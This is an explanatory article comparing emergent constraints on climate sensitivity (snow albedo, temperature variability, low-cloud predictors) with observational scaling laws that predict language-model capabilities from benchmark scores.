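# Emergent Constraints in Climate Science and Observational Scaling Laws for AI Capabilities

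## Two fields that predict from differences between models

An emergent constraint is a statistical method that climate scientists use to narrow their estimates of how the Earth will respond to carbon dioxide. AI researchers use a similar method, called an observational scaling law, to predict how well a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, the technology behind chatbots) will do at tasks that are hard to test. Both fields want to predict a quantity they can't measure directly, because nobody can double the carbon dioxide and wait for the planet to settle, or test a language model that does not exist yet. But researchers can get the quantity for dozens of existing climate models or language models, and its value differs a lot from one model to the next. If those differences track something easy to measure, researchers can use that measurement to predict the quantity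 they want.

### Climate models and the clouds they cannot resolve

A climate model is a program that solves the equations for the movement of air, water and heat on a grid covering the globe, one time step at a time. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical recent model as dividing the atmosphere into about 200 by 200 by 100 boxes, or four million. Each box has a single value for temperature, humidity and so on, so the equations leave out anything smaller than a box.

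Most clouds are smaller than a climate model's grid box. *High-resolution simulations reveal positive global warming feedback from Pacific low clouds* (Chammas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated low clouds over the Pacific directly, which required grid points 49 metres apart horizontally and 12.5 metres vertically. Each run covered a patch of ocean six kilometres square for five simulated days, whereas a climate projection has to cover the whole planet for a century or more.

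Modelling groups therefore write a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the box's averages. Physics only partly determines the formula because, as *The Impact of a Stochastic Parameterization Scheme on Climate Sensitivity in EC‐Earth* points out, the average state of a box does not uniquely fix what happens inside it. Competent groups can have good reasons for writing different formulas.

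In an early example from 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney compared models from two American laboratories. One laboratory's model produced tall convective clouds only where the air was both saturated and unstable. The other's let rising air continue through drier, stable layers without mixing with the surrounding air, so its clouds reached higher. With extra carbon dioxide, tropical high cloud decreased in a run of the first model and increased in both runs of the second. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues thought the convection formulas might well explain the difference.

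### Feedbacks and equilibrium climate sensitivity

A feedback is a change that warming causes and that then adds to the warming or takes some of it away. The Charney panel's own arithmetic is still a good way in. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre; call this ΔQ. The planet warms until it sheds that much more heat to space, so the final warming is

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

where λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. With no feedbacks at all λ is about 4, and the answer is 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and that brings λ down to about 2 and the warming up to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. This takes off perhaps another 0.3, which leaves λ at 1.7 and the warming at 2.4 °C. The panel gave λ an uncertainty of 0.8 either way. Because λ sits in the denominator,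 that even-handed error turns into a lopsided range for the warming, from 1.6 to 4.5 °C.

Low clouds mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, which Allan, Arias and colleagues wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Climate models differ most in how much sunlight they predict low clouds will reflect in a warmer world. In July 2026, Chammas and colleagues still described low marine clouds as the largest source of uncertainty in climate projections.

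Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the ΔT at the end of this arithmetic, is the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A full climate model needs thousands of simulated years to settle, according to *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020). That takes a lot of computing, so modellers estimate ECS from a shorter run. They quadruple the carbon dioxide all at once, run the model for 150 years, and plot the remaining energy imbalance against the warming so far. They then fit a straight line and extend it to the point where the imbalance reaches zero. They halve the warming at that point to estimate ECS, because a quadrupling is two doublings.

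The estimated range for the real Earth's climate sensitivity barely changed for over thirty years. The Charney panel took a lower bound of 2 °C from one laboratory's models and an upper bound of 3.5 °C from the more realistic of a second laboratory's models. It then added margins of 0.5 °C below and 1 °C above, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel called the model bounds "at best informed guesses" and gave no probability that the true value lay inside the range. The first three IPCC assessments kept the same range. The fourth raised the lower bound to 2 °C, and the fifth, in 2013, returned it to 1.5 °C. Venkatachalam Ramaswamy, a co-author of the fifth assessment's summary, told Scientific American that new observations had cast doubt on earlier simulations. By then the IPCC gave a probability of at least 66% that the true value lay inside its range.

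So much work on the models did not shrink the range partly because modellers tuned their cloud formulas to reproduce the present climate. *Mechanisms and Model Diversity of Trade-Wind Shallow Cumulus Cloud Feedbacks* notes that this only indirectly constrains how clouds will respond to warming. The historical record is of limited help, because particles from air pollution have hidden some of the greenhouse warming and the ocean has not yet fully warmed in response. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, add that the evidence comes from several disciplines, that no single strand is conclusive, and that few scientists fully understand more than one or two. Expert opinion finally shifted in 2021, when the IPCC's sixth assessment gave a 90% chance that ECS lies between 2 and 5 °C. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in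 *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, judged the newer probability distributions still approximately valid.

Meanwhile, the models themselves had become a source of data. Under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), groups around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models so that anyone can compare the results. The generations relevant here are CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. A set of models run under the same conditions is called an ensemble, and a CMIP ensemble usually has between 10 and 40 members. ECS ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C across CMIP5 and more widely, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, across CMIP6. This spread makes it harder to settle on one value, but it helps researchers study what goes along with a high ECS. They have dozens of simulated planets to compare, each with a known sensitivity and a fully recorded present-day climate.

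### Benchmarks, training compute and scaling laws

AI researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Well-known older ones include MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. Tests in which a model acts as an agent and carries out a task over many steps take more work to build and run, but their results are closer to what people want to know.

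Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a language model. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. For a model with 17 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, C is about 3.6 × 10²² operations.

A compute scaling law is a curve, fitted to language models of different sizes, that relates error to training compute. One standard form is

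L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, h is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and c and γ are fitted constants. If γ were 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor. On logarithmic axes, this remaining error falls along a straight line, so developers can train small models, measure the slope and extrapolate to a size they have not built.

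Most people care more about success at particular tasks than about text-prediction error, though, and that success changes less regularly with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on which performance rises steadily with scale, others on which it levels off, and some on which it gets worse. To forecast performance on a task, one would like a scaling law for that task.

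Fitting the curve is expensive because every point is a separate training run, and the large runs that make an extrapolation trustworthy cost the most. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from compute, and validating it took 130 experiments, the largest on models of 17 billion parameters. Most researchers cannot afford experiments on this scale. They also cannot easily use existing models instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that open model families (sets of language models of different sizes made by one developer with one recipe) usually come in only three to five sizes. Putting several families on one compute curve does not work well either, because some recipes produce much more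 capable models than others with the same compute.

Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by not using compute to compare models. They collected 77 language models from 21 families, summarised each by its scores on standard benchmarks, and predicted harder capabilities from those summaries. They didn't have to train any models or know how much compute developers had used. The models in that study, from the Llama 2 and GPT-4 era, are now outdated, but researchers still work from collections of finished models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does so too, but returns to compute, grouping language models that were initially trained with similar amounts of it.

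### Reading a scatter of points

Both methods fit a line through points, with one point per model. In an example with five imaginary climate models, X is some cloud statistic on an arbitrary scale and Y is each model's ECS in degrees.

| Climate model | X | Y | Y on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | +0.6 |
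| E | 5 | 5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

The regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For these points it is Y = 1.2 + 0.8X. The slope of 0.8 means that a climate model one unit higher on the cloud statistic tends to have an ECS 0.8 °C higher. A residual is a model's actual ECS minus the ECS the line predicts for it. Model C's residual is −0.6 °C, so its ECS is 0.6 °C lower than predicted from its cloud statistic.

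The correlation r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (all points on a downward-sloping line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (all points on an upward-sloping line), and here it is 0.94. R² is the share of the variation in Y that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the five Y values from their average add up to 7.2, and their squared distances from the line add up to 0.8, so R² is 1 − 0.8/7.2, or 0.89. With a single predictor, R² equals r squared.

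The p-value measures only how often chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero if X and Y had no linear relation. For these five points, the standard test gives 0.016, or about one time in sixty.

Suppose a sixth case has a known X of 2.5 and an unknown Y. The line gives a Y of 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.2 °C. Climate scientists and AI researchers both make this kind of prediction, with better data and more careful equations, but the sixth case is different in each field.

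| | Emergent constraint | Observational scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Population | An ensemble of climate models, usually 10 to 40 | Existing language models from many families (77 in Ruan and colleagues) |
| Predictor (X) | A feature of the simulated present-day climate, such as a cloud statistic | Measures derived from standard benchmark scores |
| Target (Y) | A future response, such as ECS | A complex capability, such as success as an agent |
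| What supplies the new X | Observations of the real Earth | Benchmark scores of a language model left out of the fit, often a stronger one |
| When Y can be checked | Never directly for ECS; after decades for some other targets | As soon as someone runs the harder test on that language model |

All six cases in the AI column are language models, but the climate column has five programs followed by a planet, and it is an open question whether the planet belongs to the same population as the programs.

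The two fields differ just as sharply in the last row. Williamson and colleagues contrast climate projection with hurricane forecasting, which uses nearly the same equations for the atmosphere. Because hurricanes recur, forecasters can see which formulas did well and rebuild their models around them, and the spread of forecasts shrinks over the years. Climate scientists have only one planet following one path, which they must predict before they observe it. ECS is even harder to check because, as Sherwood and colleagues observe, every measure of climate sensitivity refers to a hypothetical scenario that has never happened on Earth. Capability prediction is much closer to hurricane forecasting in this respect. Ruan and colleagues preregistered their fitted laws and committed to reporting how accurate they proved on future language models.

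## How an emergent constraint is built

To build an emergent constraint, researchers choose a feature of today's climate as the predictor X and a future response as the target Y, and compute both in every climate model of an ensemble. They fit a straight line through the points,

Y = a + bX + error

where the error is each climate model's residual. Then they measure X on the real Earth and take the value of Y that the line gives there. One climate model supplies only one point, so nobody can find the line by studying a single model, however closely. Williamson and colleagues give this as the reason for the word "emergent".

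Least squares sets the slope b to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. It also makes the line pass through the average of all the points, so the prediction has a second form that is often easier to think with:

estimate of Y = average Y + b × (observed X − average X)

In the example with five imaginary climate models and a slope of 0.8, an observed X of 2.5 is half a unit below average, so the estimated ECS is 3.2 °C, which is 0.4 °C below the average of 3.6 °C. The observation affects the central estimate only through its distance from the ensemble average. If the observed X equals that average, the central estimate stays at the average ECS, however tight the correlation.

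### Snow albedo feedback

Schlund and colleagues trace the method to work on the water cycle in 2002 and on snow in 2006. The snow case is easier to follow and still among the most convincing. Albedo is the share of sunlight a surface reflects, and snow albedo feedback is the extra warming that comes from losing reflective snow. The strength of this feedback varied by a factor of three across the climate models of the mid-2000s.

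Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, first worked out where the disagreement came from. The strength of the feedback is the product of two factors. The first is how much the planet's reflectivity, seen from space, changes when the ground's albedo changes. Most climate models agreed on this to within about 10%, with a change at the ground producing a change about half as large at the top of the atmosphere. The second is how much the ground's albedo falls for each degree of warming, and the threefold spread appeared in this factor.

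Testing that second factor directly would take about a century of observations. But snow also retreats across the northern continents every spring, as the sun strengthens and the land warms. Hall and Qu therefore defined the same ratio twice, for northern land outside the tropics, in 17 climate models:

X = change in albedo from April to May ÷ change in temperature from April to May

Y = change in April albedo from the 20th to the 22nd century ÷ change in April temperature over the same period

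Across the 17 models, r² was 0.92 and the slope was close to one. The response of a climate model's snow to spring warming therefore predicted the size of its response to long-term warming, not just how it ranked against other models. Hall and Qu attributed this to snow adjusting to temperature so quickly that it matters little whether the warming takes a month or two centuries.

Spring also comes every year, so the satellite record of nearly 20 years was long enough to estimate the average change in albedo from April to May with a small statistical error. Three of the climate models came very close to the observed range. Eleven had too weak a feedback, and three had too strong a feedback, though by no more than 20%. The satellites recorded reflected light in only one visible band, so analysts had to convert this to an albedo for all sunlight. Hall and Qu thought this could widen the error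 somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between the observations and the models with the weakest feedback. For those models to be right, the satellites would have to have overstated the spring drop in albedo by a factor of two.

Hall and Qu wanted modelling groups to correct the spring snow in their models and expected the projections to converge once they had, but they did not estimate the Earth's future feedback. Bowman, Cressie and colleagues, including Hall and Qu, made that estimate in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints* (2018), using 25 CMIP5 models and newer satellite data. The correlation was 0.86 and the fitted line was Y = 0.05 + 1.11X. The observed X was −0.87% per degree, which gives a Y of about −0.92% per degree. The average climate model already had an X of −0.86, so the observation hardly changed the central estimate, but it counted against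 the models far from the average on either side.

### A worked example for climate sensitivity

ECS has been by far the most popular target for emergent constraints. How well a climate model reproduces the warming since the 19th century is a poor predictor of its ECS, though it is the obvious one to try. *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability* (Cox, Huntingford and Williamson, 2018) plotted the two against each other and found no useful relationship. Climate models with high and low sensitivity both match the record reasonably well, because they also differ in how much heat the ocean takes up and in the net heating that drives the warming.

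Cox and colleagues therefore removed the warming trend and studied the fluctuations around it. A planet with a high ECS has a small λ, meaning that it sheds little extra heat for each degree of warming. It is therefore slow to lose the extra heat of an unusually warm year, so its temperature should wander further from the trend and take longer to return. From a one-equation model of global temperature they derived a measure that combines both effects:

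Ψ = σ / √(−ln α)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly global temperature around its trend, and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. Ψ increases with both. For example, hypothetical values of 0.10 °C for σ and 0.55 for α give a Ψ of about 0.13.

Cox and colleagues divided the years 1880 to 2016 into overlapping 55-year windows, subtracted a linear trend within each window, calculated Ψ from what was left, and averaged it over the windows. The central estimate changed little when they tried other window lengths. They used 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre, so that centres with many entries would not dominate the fit. Where a centre had several versions, they took the one closest to the observed warming, and they kept the 23 remaining runs to check the result. They calculated Ψ for the real Earth in the same way from HadCRUT4, a record of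 measured global temperatures.

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, refitted the line to these data and published its coefficients. The intercept is 1.23 and the slope is 12.06, so each additional 0.01 in Ψ goes with about 0.12 °C more ECS. The observed Ψ is 0.13. Putting the numbers together,

ECS = 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13 = 2.80 °C

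which matches the 2.8 °C that Cox and colleagues had published. Williamson and Sansom judged by eye that the climate models average a Ψ of around 0.15, and at that value the line gives 3.04 °C. The constraint puts the Earth below that because its temperature has fluctuated a little less than the average climate model's.

This example follows the same procedure as the snow example but requires more trust. In the snow case, X and Y are the same ratio measured over different lengths of time, whereas here a statistic of yearly temperatures stands in for the sum of every feedback in the climate system. ECS constraints typically have looser fits. When Schlund and colleagues recomputed 11 published predictors of ECS across CMIP5, the best had an R² of 0.41, compared with 0.92 for Hall and Qu's snow constraint.

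### Predictors that use clouds

Most other ECS constraints involve clouds, especially the low clouds over subtropical oceans that matter most in CMIP5. Three well-known predictors relate to these clouds in different ways.

In 2014, Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne proposed looking at mixing in the lower troposphere, roughly the bottom three kilometres of the atmosphere. Low clouds form in a moist layer next to the sea surface, with drier air above. Mixing between the two carries water vapour up out of the cloud layer. Warmer air holds more vapour, so the same mixing removes more moisture as the planet warms. A climate model that starts with strong mixing should therefore dry out its low clouds faster, and so have a higher ECS.

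As Schlund and colleagues describe it, the predictor is the sum of two parts. The small-scale part uses the differences in temperature and humidity between about 1.5 and 3 kilometres up, in the parts of the tropics where air rises fastest, to indicate how much unresolved convection is stirring the air in each grid box. The large-scale part compares two kinds of circulation that the grid resolves, one in which air rises only a short way before spreading out and one in which it rises to great heights. Nobody measures these vertical motions across whole oceans, so the real-world value comes from a reanalysis, which is a weather model run over past decades and continually corrected with observations. Williamson and Sansom caution that the error in X may be quite large when a reanalysis is used as the observation.

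Brient and Schneider (2016) studied clouds over the driest quarter of the tropical ocean, judged by humidity about five kilometres up. Dry air at that height marks regions where air is sinking and clouds stay low. They calculated the share of incoming sunlight these clouds reflect, removed the seasonal cycle, and regressed the remaining variations on sea surface temperature. The slope of this regression is each climate model's X. The observed value in Williamson and Sansom's table is −0.96 per cent per degree, so the clouds reflect less sunlight when the water is warmer than usual. In a climate model with a more negative slope, the share of sunlight reflected falls more as the sea warms, so the model should have a higher ECS.

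Zhai and colleagues (2015) used the seasonal cycle that Brient and Schneider had removed. Their X is the change in low cloud area per degree of seasonal change in sea temperature, in regions of sinking air between 20 and 40 degrees latitude in both hemispheres. Satellites carrying radar and lidar supply the observed cloud cover. This is the closest of the three to Hall and Qu's method, because it treats the response to the seasons as a small version of the response to carbon dioxide. Zhai and colleagues confirmed that the response of low cloud to sea temperature over a century of simulated warming also correlated with ECS, which supports the comparison within the climate models. However, low cloud is more complicated than snow, which melts when it gets warm. Low cloud also depends on winds, humidity and the stability of the air, which may not change with the seasons as they do when carbon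 dioxide rises.

### Different answers for the same planet

These constraints all estimate the real Earth's ECS, but their estimates disagree. The central estimates below come from the original papers as Schlund and colleagues report them, except the one based on the Hadley circulation (the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics), which comes from Williamson and colleagues.

| Predictor | Central estimate of ECS |
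|---|---|
| Southern edge of the Hadley circulation | 2.5 °C |
| Temperature variability (Ψ) | 2.8 °C |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern midlatitudes | 3.6 °C |
| Seasonal change in marine low cloud | 3.9 °C |
| Response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature | 4.0 °C |
| Lower-tropospheric mixing | about 4 °C |

Williamson and colleagues put the usual range for cloud-based constraints at 3.5 to 4.1 °C and note that temperature-based constraints tend to be lower. Two that use the cooling of the last ice age give 2.3 and 3.1 °C. An exception is the lowest number in the table, which comes from a predictor that was linked to ECS through midlatitude clouds. Reported values for the same constraint also vary. For the mixing constraint, Williamson and colleagues give 4.5 °C, while Schlund and colleagues give "about 4", which is probably the better reading of the original because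 Sherwood is a co-author of their paper.

The gap between 2.8 and 4 °C is large. Even the lower limit of ECS in the 2014 mixing paper, about 3 °C, is above the central estimate of Cox and colleagues, who acknowledged the conflict.

Williamson and colleagues cite Caldwell and colleagues (2018), who showed that many of these predictors are correlated across climate models, largely because they all track how much sunlight clouds reflect in a warmer world. It would be less puzzling if the predictors were unrelated, because each could then be picking up a separate part of the climate response. Suppose models with high mixing also tend to have a high Ψ, but the Earth has high mixing and a low Ψ. The Earth would then be unlike most of the models, and either one of the measurements is off or the Earth does not follow a relationship the models share. Some of the correlations may also be accidents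 of a small sample.

Williamson and Sansom argue that the probability distributions behind the published answers are incompatible, because each analysis treats everything except its own predictor as random scatter. Using the mixing constraint means assuming that Ψ adds no information once mixing is known, and using Ψ means assuming the same about mixing. Averaging the answers would not reconcile them, because the average is consistent with neither assumption. A proper combination would have to model how the predictors vary together.

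### Conditions for a useful constraint

For a constraint to be useful, X has to vary widely between climate models compared with the error in measuring it. In the snow data of Bowman and colleagues, the standard deviation of X across the climate models was 0.244, about six times the observational error of 0.04, so the measurement was precise enough to distinguish a typical climate model from an unusual one. Williamson and colleagues give a contrasting case, a 2015 proposal to constrain the total cloud feedback from how clouds respond to year-to-year climate variations. The uncertainty in the observed value is large relative to the spread between climate models, so that constraint is of limited use even though the relationship looks strong.

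The values from the climate models also need to be steady. A simulated century contains chance fluctuations just as a real one does, and if these change a model's X or Y by about as much as the models differ from one another, they obscure the line. The method therefore depends on the models disagreeing. If modelling groups could solve every equation exactly, their points would all coincide and there would be no line to fit.

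The observed X should also fall well inside the range of the ensemble. The line is fitted to the climate models in that range, and extending it past them means guessing that the trend continues. Hall and Qu's satellite value had climate models on both sides. The observed Ψ was within the range of the less sensitive climate models and outside that of the more sensitive ones, which is ideal because it separates the two groups without extrapolation. Observational scaling laws are often deliberately used outside the range, to predict the capabilities of a language model stronger than any in the fit.

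More climate models help, provided they are reasonably independent. But the most demanding condition is that the relationship hold both across climate models and in the real climate. A relationship can fail to hold even across models. Williamson and colleagues describe an ensemble made by varying the uncertain settings of one British climate model, HadCM3. Across those versions, the change in how much heat clouds trap was highly correlated with ECS, but across ensembles of models from different centres the correlation was absent. It apparently came from equations that every version of HadCM3 shared, and a researcher with only that ensemble could have mistaken it for a property of the real climate.

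Ensembles from many centres help prevent that mistake, because a relationship that holds across different sets of equations is less likely to come from any one of them, but they don't reveal an error that all the centres share. For ECS, applying the relationship to the Earth depends on physical argument, because the Earth's ECS can't be measured directly and plotted alongside the models' values.

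## How an observational scaling law is built

Climate scientists usually pick a predictor because a physical argument links it to the target. Ruan and colleagues had no such argument for any single benchmark. They reduced many benchmark scores to a few numbers with a standard statistical procedure and used those numbers as X.

### From eight scores to three components

Ruan and colleagues began with a table that had a row for each of 77 base models and a column for each of eight benchmarks. A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and tests of school science (ARC-C), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and work in several languages (XWinograd). Most scores came from a public leaderboard. The team ran missing tests themselves under the leaderboard's rules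 and estimated the scores they still lacked, less than 1% of the table.

The columns are strongly correlated, because a language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. In a regression on all eight, it would be hard to separate their effects, and adding a few models could change the weights a lot. Principal component analysis replaces the eight scores with uncorrelated ones. It treats each language model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark and the origin at the average of all the points, then finds the direction in which the points spread out most. A direction is a set of eight weights, and a model's position along it is the weighted sum of its eight scores, each measured from that benchmark's average. This position is the model's first principal component, or PC-1. PC-2 is the position along the direction of greatest remaining spread, at right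 angles to the first, and PC-3 is defined in the same way.

PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between the 77 models, and the first three components accounted for about 97%. So if all eight scores were rebuilt from three numbers per model, the squared errors would add up to only about 3% of the original variation. Ruan and colleagues kept three components for this reason, and because using three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. PC-1 is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the other two give more weight to mathematics and programming.

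Combining benchmarks also widens the range over which X is informative. The smallest and largest Pythia models, with 70 million and 12 billion parameters, both score about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions. On HellaSwag they score 27% and 70%. Among strong models, HellaSwag scores level off while MMLU scores still differ. PC-1 draws on both benchmarks and kept rising across about five orders of magnitude of training compute.

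Principal component analysis has no error term. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that its components therefore fit the quirks of the chosen benchmarks too closely. Social scientists often use a latent factor model for this kind of data, which treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus an error.

### The equations

Three relationships connect compute, components and target. For simplicity they appear here in terms of accuracy, though the original paper writes them for error.

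S = θ log C + ν

P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Y = σ(P) = 1 / (1 + e^(−P))

In the first equation, C is training compute and S stands for a language model's components. Each model family has its own constants θ and ν. θ is how much a component rises for each tenfold increase in compute, and ν sets the starting level. In families with a consistent recipe, a straight-line fit of PC-1 against log compute had an R² above 0.9. The fit was usually looser for PC-2 and PC-3.

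The second equation adds up the three components, S₁ to S₃, with weights β and a constant α. The sum P is a single index of how ready a language model is for one particular target. The third turns the index into an accuracy Y between 0 and 1, using the S-shaped function σ, the sigmoid. (The full version also allows for a minimum accuracy of up to 20%, but in most fits this came out as zero.)

The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family. The method therefore assumes that two language models with the same components will do equally well on the target, whoever built them and however they were trained.

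Compute appears only in the first equation, which isn't needed to make a prediction. Benchmark scores give S, S gives P, and P gives Y. The method can therefore handle a model like GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Because their graphs show compute on the horizontal axis and could suggest that predictions require it, Ruan and colleagues added a clarification in July 2024, two months after the paper first came out.

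### Why the line bends

An index of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 62%, and an index of 1.5 gives 82%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Raising the index to 2.5 adds only 11 more points and brings the accuracy to 92%, and going from 3.5 to 4.5 adds less than 2. A straight line would soon predict accuracies above 100%.

The shape also has a more substantive reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a score rises roughly in proportion to capability except where the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard. A weak language model fails nearly every question, so a small improvement barely changes its score, and a very strong one has almost no questions left to get right. Between these extremes, each improvement lets the model answer more questions correctly. If the questions are all about equally difficult, models begin to answer them correctly at nearly the same level of capability,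 so the curve is steep. The research organisation Epoch AI fits a separate curve of this kind to each benchmark in its capability index, and expects the benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly.

Two-digit multiplication was one of the targets in the 2024 study. P is a weighted sum of benchmark scores because each of its components is, and Ruan and colleagues published its weights. They left GSM8K out of this predictor because it tests school mathematics, which may already include the skill they wanted to predict. The table applies the published weights to Qwen1.5 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

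| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.620 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| ARC-C | 0.542 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| HellaSwag | 0.785 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Winogrande | 0.713 | −0.63 | −0.45 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.511 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| XWinograd | 0.752 | 6.80 | 5.12 |
| HumanEval | 0.348 | 6.52 | 2.27 |
| Constant | | | −8.00 |
| **Index P** | | | **1.50** |

The predicted accuracy is σ(1.50), or 82%. This is an extrapolation, because the fit for arithmetic tasks used only language models trained with up to 2.1 × 10²² operations, and Qwen1.5 7B was trained with eight times that.

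The weights give a combination of scores that tracked multiplication performance across the models in the fit. Other combinations might have tracked it about as well, so the weights don't explain how language models multiply. The largest contribution by far comes from a multilingual test with no obvious connection to arithmetic, and a better score on Winogrande slightly lowers the prediction.

### Capability in units of compute

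An index of 1.50 means little on its own, so Ruan and colleagues converted it into the compute that a reference family would need to reach the same index. They chose Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that was then in wide use. For multiplication, the line through the Llama 2 models is

P = 2.22 log₁₀ C − 4.45

with C in units of 10²¹ operations. The largest Llama 2 model used 840 of these units, which gives an index of 2.04. Its benchmark scores give 2.01, so the two routes agree well for this model.

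Solving the same equation for C gives the conversion:

log₁₀ C = (P + 4.45) / 2.22

Qwen1.5 7B has an index of 1.50, which gives a C of about 480 units. Its developers used 168 units, so the Qwen recipe was nearly three times as efficient as Llama 2's for this task.

The conversion depends on the task. Microsoft's Phi-2 used about 23 units of compute. On two-digit multiplication, the published formulas make it equivalent to a Llama 2 model that used about 270 units, but on three-digit subtraction the equivalent is only 84. Even the lower figure makes Phi-2 look very efficient. Ruan and colleagues suspected that the 23 units were an undercount, because Phi's developers trained it partly on text generated by other models and the total excludes the compute used to generate that text.

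### What the method was for

The first application concerned abilities that researchers had called emergent. Unlike in climate science, the word here describes an ability that seems to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. If such jumps are real, nobody can predict them from smaller models. Ruan and colleagues suspected that the jumps were often steep curves measured at too few points. They tested this on four tasks from a 2022 list by Wei and colleagues: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication.

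The fitted slopes show how the illusion could arise. For three-digit subtraction, the index rises by 5.5 for every tenfold increase in Llama 2 compute. Accuracy goes from 10% to 90% as the index rises by 4.4, which takes only about a sixfold increase in compute. A family with one model below that range and the next above it would seem to acquire subtraction suddenly. For unscrambling words, the index rises by 2.0 for every tenfold increase, so the same gain in accuracy takes roughly a 160-fold increase. With dozens of language models from many families, some fall in the middle of even the steep curve.

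The second application was to agents. AgentBench and AgentBoard test language models on tasks that take many rounds of action, and Ruan and colleagues used the overall score on each as Y. Agent tests require models that follow instructions, so they built a new table of instruction-tuned models, including commercial ones. Three components accounted for nearly 99% of the variation in this table. They held out the top tenth of models on each test (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard) and predicted their scores from those of the weaker models. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, received the largest weight in both predictions. Both agent tests and the models are now outdated, but the method's main attraction is still that it predicts agent scores from question-and-answer tests, which are easier to run.

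A third application asked whether a prompting technique would still help stronger language models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out its reasoning before answering. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without the technique and another to scores with it, again leaving GSM8K out of the predictor. Self-consistency, which samples five chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer, got a curve of its own. The published curves give these accuracies at the compute of the smallest and largest Llama 2 models:

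| Prompting method | At the compute of Llama 2 7B | At the compute of Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

A researcher who tried chain-of-thought prompting only on the small model would see a gain of about 10 points and could easily miss how much larger the gain is on bigger models.

The method still requires running the target test on every language model in the fit. Ruan and colleagues showed how to test fewer models by choosing families that cover the range of components well. For the prompting experiments, 12 models chosen this way gave nearly the same curves as the full set of 47.

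### Known scores and forecast scores

In all these applications, the language model had already been trained and tested on the standard benchmarks. *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) points out that this limits the method's usefulness for developers, because someone has already paid for the training by the time the benchmark scores it relies on are available. Developers can use the method to save the cost of running a difficult test, or to estimate what a strong score on ordinary benchmarks implies about dangerous or valuable capabilities, but not to predict how strong next year's models will be.

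Forecasting needs an additional step, because a language model that does not exist has no benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, set out the two steps explicitly. They first fitted a straight line that predicts a general measure of capability, Z, from the release date or from training compute. Then they fitted a sigmoid from Z to the target:

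Z = c × date + d

Y = σ(eZ + f)

where c, d, e and f are fitted constants. For the line they used only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had matched. For the sigmoid they used every language model they had, on the assumption that frontier models turn capability into benchmark scores in the same way as the rest.

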